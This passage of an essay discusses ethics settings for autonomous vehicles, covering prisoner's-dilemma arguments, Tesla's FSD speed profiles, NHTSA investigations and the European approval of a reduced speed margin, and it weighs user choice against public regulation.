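| | Others choose impartial | Others choose selfish |
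|---|---|---|
| This person chooses impartial | 100 | 600 |
| This person chooses selfish | 0 | 500 |

Choosing the selfish setting lowers a person's own risk by 100 in either column. But if everybody chooses it, everybody's risk is 500 instead of 100. A mandatory impartial setting would prevent this, and people who understood the table would have a selfish reason to vote for it.

Contissa and colleagues describe surveys from 2015 with a similar pattern. People approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of regulation that would require cars to minimise deaths. People who dislike a mandatory setting may keep driving themselves, so the rule could lead to more deaths if self-driving cars are safer.

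The argument from common interest also relies on people spending similar amounts of time riding in cars and walking near them. For someone who rides everywhere, the risk in the example is zero if all cars are selfish and 100 if all are impartial. (In reality a selfish car could also hit someone in another car.) For someone who never rides, the figures are 500 and zero. These two people don't face a prisoner's dilemma, and a common rule would have to be justified to the rider on grounds of fairness.

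People would also have to agree on the rule. In another of Contissa and colleagues' examples, driving on gives one pedestrian a 90 per cent risk of death, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60 per cent risk. Driving on minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 1.8 for swerving. A rule based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of protecting the worst-off person would require swerving, because nobody would then have a risk above 60 per cent. Contissa and colleagues prefer minimising expected deaths, because someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would have a 22.5 per cent chance of dying from driving on and a 45 per cent chance from swerving.

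*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. Leaving them out may avoid programming a choice of victim, but somebody still has to choose the car's speed, following distance and braking threshold.

### The driving styles people can choose now

Speed probably matters more than the knob in practice, because it affects the risk on every trip, not only in rare dilemmas. Tesla's driver-assistance system, long sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), offers several driving profiles, even though the driver must supervise it throughout. The fastest profile is called "Mad Max". According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla promised higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its "Hurry" profile. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*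 adds that the mode first appeared in testing in 2018 and Tesla removed it after a public outcry.

When the mode returned in October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information. The agency also said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025). It had already opened a wider investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million vehicles.

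That investigation is mainly about traffic violations, not the profiles. In its December letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA listed running red lights, entering opposing lanes, using the wrong lane and violations at railway crossings as examples of the alleged defect. It requested 33 pieces of information about each incident, including the software version and whether the system had alerted the driver, but not the driving profile. That omission will make it harder to learn whether the faster profiles cause more violations.

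Drivers have lost one way to make the car more cautious. Version 13 of FSD let them limit how far the car exceeded the speed limit, for example to 10 per cent. In October 2025, an owner complained to NHTSA (2025) that version 14 no longer allowed this in the "Standard" profile. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal to July 2026, so Tesla may have removed the feature in stages. TechRadar's *Det var ikke mig, der kørte* describes a journalist whose car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone on the Standard profile. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 2.4 times the distance to stop from 78 km/h as from 50 km/h once the brakes are applied.

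The driver remains liable for such speeds. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and rejected the driver's excuse that the software had been driving. Drivers can still intervene, so holding them liable isn't unreasonable. But the driver only chose among profiles whose speeds Tesla had set.

That reasoning doesn't work for a driverless taxi. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA has four reports and no crashes on record, and it has not decided whether to investigate.

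### Europe limits the choice

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a version of Tesla's system that let the driver choose to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (September 2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) urged the European Commission and member states to reject this function.

Germany's transport minister supported EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). German authorities wanted a smaller speed margin and a name other than "Full Self-Driving", according to the Romanian news report *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*. RDW approved both changes on 3 November at Tesla's request. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The new maximum margin is 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed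 Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), and the margin returns to zero each time the car starts (UA.News, *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*).

The difference is large for a pedestrian. Suppose a child steps out 14 metres ahead of a car in a 30 km/h zone, the brakes take effect after one second, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Time saved per kilometre | Impact speed |
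|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 | Stops in time |
| 33 km/h (10% over) | 11 seconds | 15 km/h |
| 45 km/h (50% over) | 40 seconds | 42 km/h |

In this example, even the smaller margin turns a near miss into a collision. The passenger gains 11 seconds per kilometre, and the child bears nearly all the harm.

By late November, nine other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval of the update. Italy's endorsement had brought support for EU-wide approval to 12 of the 27 member states, three fewer than needed (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

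### Four ways to divide the decision

Letting users set the trade-off suits the spam filter, and there is a serious argument for it in cars too. A passenger knows things that no regulator can, such as whether she is taking someone to hospital, and she may object to a company making moral choices for her. But the argument holds only if she gives proper weight to the people she endangers, and she has little incentive to. It is also uncertain whether people use such controls well, since the slider experiments showed mainly that people like having them.

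Fixed limits keep some of that freedom and cap the harm to others. If the law allowed passengers to value their own lives at no more than twice a stranger's, a car with an ethical knob would never kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a risk of death below 50 per cent. The range of settings needs a limit at both ends, because needless stops are dangerous too. But somebody still has to choose the limits, and may choose badly. Users may also come to see a permitted margin of 10 per cent as a recommendation, although resetting it to zero at every start makes this less likely.

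A collective rule gives everyone the same setting. It treats strangers equally, solves the prisoner's dilemma and lets voters hold someone responsible. Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act moves in this direction for crash dilemmas by giving human life priority over other interests and ruling out weighing lives by personal characteristics. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) nevertheless refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas. The act's principles also don't determine how fast a car should drive past a school. A single detailed rule would repeat any mistake in every car and suit some roads better than others.

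The fourth arrangement lets people choose, records the setting and charges them for its effects. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. Suppose a faster profile saves 3 seconds per kilometre and causes one extra death every 100 million kilometres. At the earlier value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, the added risk costs 11.6 cents per kilometre, while the time saved is worth about 1.7 cents to a driver who values an hour at $20. If charged the full cost, that driver would choose the slower profile. A regulator wouldn't need to ban the faster one, so someone with an urgent reason could still use it.

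This arrangement is weak because compensation doesn't bring anyone back to life, and a rich driver can afford to impose more risk than a poor one. It also needs good evidence of how much risk each profile adds, which nobody will have if investigators don't record the profile. Driving therefore seems to need limits set by a public authority, with liability as an incentive to be careful within them. The manufacturer should share that liability when it has chosen the speeds and removed the driver's means of lowering them.
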